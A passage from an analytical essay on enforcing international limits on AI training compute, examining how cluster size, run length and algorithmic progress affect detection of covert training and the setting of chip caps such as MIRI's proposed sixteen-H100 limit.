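Electricity records show a similar pattern. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of commercial customers have comparable loads. New chips also need less power for the same work, and Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at 1.6x a year. At that rate, a new cluster as fast as 10,000 H100s would need only about 1 megawatt after five years, though a hidden stock of old chips would not become more efficient.

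Between 1,000 and 10,000 chips, the daily risk of detection through physical evidence rises much faster than the number of chips, so a smaller cluster running for longer is harder to detect this way. The hazard model treats each day as a new opportunity for discovery. It therefore overstates how much a longer run adds to the chance of detection from such evidence, since a thousandth satellite picture of an unremarkable building reveals hardly more than the first.

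A longer run also gives employees more time to quit, quarrel with their managers or talk to a journalist. Small sites employ fewer people and attract less notice, but staff numbers probably don't shrink in proportion to chips, since even a small cluster needs somebody to repair servers and somebody to manage training. If a two-year run on 1,000 chips needs half the staff of a two-month run on 12,000, it involves six times as many person-months in which someone could report it. If 20 insiders each had a 2% chance a year of reporting the project, the chance of exposure over two years would be 55%.

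Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among 28 ways of checking compliance. Scher's model is the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to informants' families might help where reporting is dangerous. Scher also suggests regular interviews with researchers who have the relevant skills, perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide. A project lasting several years would have to get its staff through several rounds of interviews, while a two-month project might avoid them altogether.

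*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections of suspect sites and the records of companies that supply data centres. Such inspections are getting harder as training across many small sites improves, although each extra site is another place where someone might notice the project.

Inspectors should therefore rely on different evidence for clusters of different sizes. Satellites and electricity records will probably expose a cluster of 10,000 chips quickly, so run length hardly matters. That evidence is weak at 1,000 chips and almost absent at 100. The remaining evidence comes mostly from people and paperwork, and it accumulates over time. A longer run is probably riskier for the violator below about 1,000 chips, though nobody has measured by how much.

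Clusters that escape physical detection could still perform a great deal of computation. In two years, a thousand H100s could perform 62 times the 10^24 FLOP at which the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues prohibits training, so satellites alone could not enforce such a limit.

### Every chip cap assumes a duration

A rule can instead limit how many chips anyone may hold without monitoring. Its drafters have to decide how long they expect a violator to train, even if they never write the number down. Rearranging the compute formula gives the cap:

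N = C / (peak speed × u × T)

C is the training compute the rule is meant to prevent a cluster from reaching, and T is the longest run its drafters consider realistic. Doubling T halves the cap. The next table uses 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.

| Longest run assumed | Cap for 10^24 FLOP | Cap for 10^25 FLOP | Cap for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 128 H100s | 1,280 | 12,800 |
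| 9 months | 43 | 430 | 4,300 |
| 2 years | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5 years | 6 | 64 | 640 |

A drafter who based the cap only on the usual length of frontier runs would allow eight times as many chips as one who assumed violators would train for two years. Assuming the slower speed of 16-bit arithmetic would double every cap in the table, but a violator who managed to use 8 bits would then need only half the expected time.

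*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, are the two other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that limit computing speed, and they imply very different run durations. Dividing each proposal's compute limit by the speed at which it starts to require a licence gives the time the largest unlicensed cluster would need to reach that limit. The calculation uses peak 16-bit speed, which equals a chip's useful output at 8 bits and 50% utilisation.

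| Proposal | Largest cluster outside monitoring or licensing | Time to reach regulated training | Time to reach prohibited training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 7.3 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 H100s | 116 days (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 H100s | 3.2 years (10^25 FLOP) | 320 years (10^27 FLOP) |

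The other two proposals have longer times in the last column because they allow far more training, even though their unlicensed clusters are also larger. Under *Keep the Future Human*, an unlicensed cluster could reach the regulated level in an ordinary training run of just under four months. The speed limit therefore does little to enforce the compute limit at that level.

### Why MIRI chose 16 chips

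Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In notes on Article V of their draft agreement, they explain why they set the cap at sixteen H100s. An undeclared cluster of that size could feasibly reach the monitored level of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but it would need two years to reach the prohibited level, which they call "somewhat impractical". Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so they expect few hobbyists to exceed the limit. A lower cap would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that a cap of eight might become necessary.

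MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives as a further reason that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. It also concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably. Detection therefore depends mainly on people disclosing the run, and a cluster this small might need only two or three people.

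The assumption that a two-year run is impractical has more support. No published language-model run has lasted eight months, and Rahman estimates that the longest worthwhile run under such a treaty is 740 days, or about two years. For an owner with a fixed stock of chips, the estimate was about 900 days, which would lower the cap from 16 chips to 13. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about number formats and utilisation.

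The cap gives much less protection against further training of existing models. For models made before the agreement, the draft prohibits additional training above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in 73 days, which is shorter than an ordinary frontier run. Extending that time to two years would require a cap of one or two chips. Since anyone can download capable models, this is probably the greater weakness of the proposal.

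### The objection that 16 is too few

A forum commenter argued that the cap of 16 H100s was stricter than necessary. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match them at 50% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so the commenter thought it would be enough to keep runs of that size out of reach for about 50 years. A cap of 64 H100s would do that even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. Another commenter added that a frontier model would not fit into the memory of 16 chips.

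One of the proposal's authors replied that the two sides were considering different limits. The agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times as much. The author also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the time needed to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 1,000 years. Dividing that by 500 gives the two years in the draft, so the arithmetic is not in dispute.

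MIRI argues for the lower limit on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP can already produce near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24. AI companies have also begun to say they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI would rather forgo some useful models than discover the dangerous level by crossing it. Someone who considers today's largest models safe has little reason to accept that trade-off.

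The time a patient owner would actually need differs from both sides' figures and depends on how fast public algorithms improve. If they improved 3x a year, the waiting formula for a fixed stock implies that 16 H100s could, in about seven years, match a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, provided so small a model could have that capability. With 64 chips, it would take six years. If algorithms improved 1.5x a year, the times would be 17 and 14 years. Progress would use up the reader's one-time allowance for a tenfold improvement in about two years at the faster rate and six at the slower one. Whether the agreement actually slows research therefore matters more than whether the cap is 16 or 64 chips.

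### Why caps have to fall

A cap has to shrink as fast as algorithms improve to keep the same capability out of reach, so a delay before the agreement starts also weakens it. MIRI expects a treaty of this kind to take effect one or two years after it is proposed. If algorithms improve 3x per year, 16 chips would be equivalent to 48 of the same chips at the time of the proposal after a one-year delay, or 144 after two years. To keep its original strength, the cap would have to be about five chips after one year, or about two chips after two years.

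Slowing research makes the cap fall more slowly, but it also makes longer runs worthwhile, which lowers the starting point. If drafters take the optimal run length for a fixed stock, 1/g_S, as their T, the initial cap is

N = C × g_S / (peak speed × u)

The table shows the result for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at the start.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run | Cap at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
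|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 10.9 months | 35 H100s | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5x | 30 months | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.2x | 5.5 years | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

If progress is fast, the cap starts high but becomes unworkable within three years, while under slow progress it starts low and hardly needs changing. Drafters who use today's short run lengths to justify a high cap should therefore also plan to cut it by two thirds every year.

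Under the draft agreement, the head of its technical body could lower the cap or the compute thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would both sit on that council, and either could veto the change.

Lower caps would also be harder to enforce. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable", and cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less capacity than that. Researchers could therefore use exempt clusters to do some of the work that forces the cap down. At every rate in the table, the cap falls below eight chips within two years. From then on, enforcement would depend on tracking individual chips from the factory, which would not cover chips already missing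 from the register.
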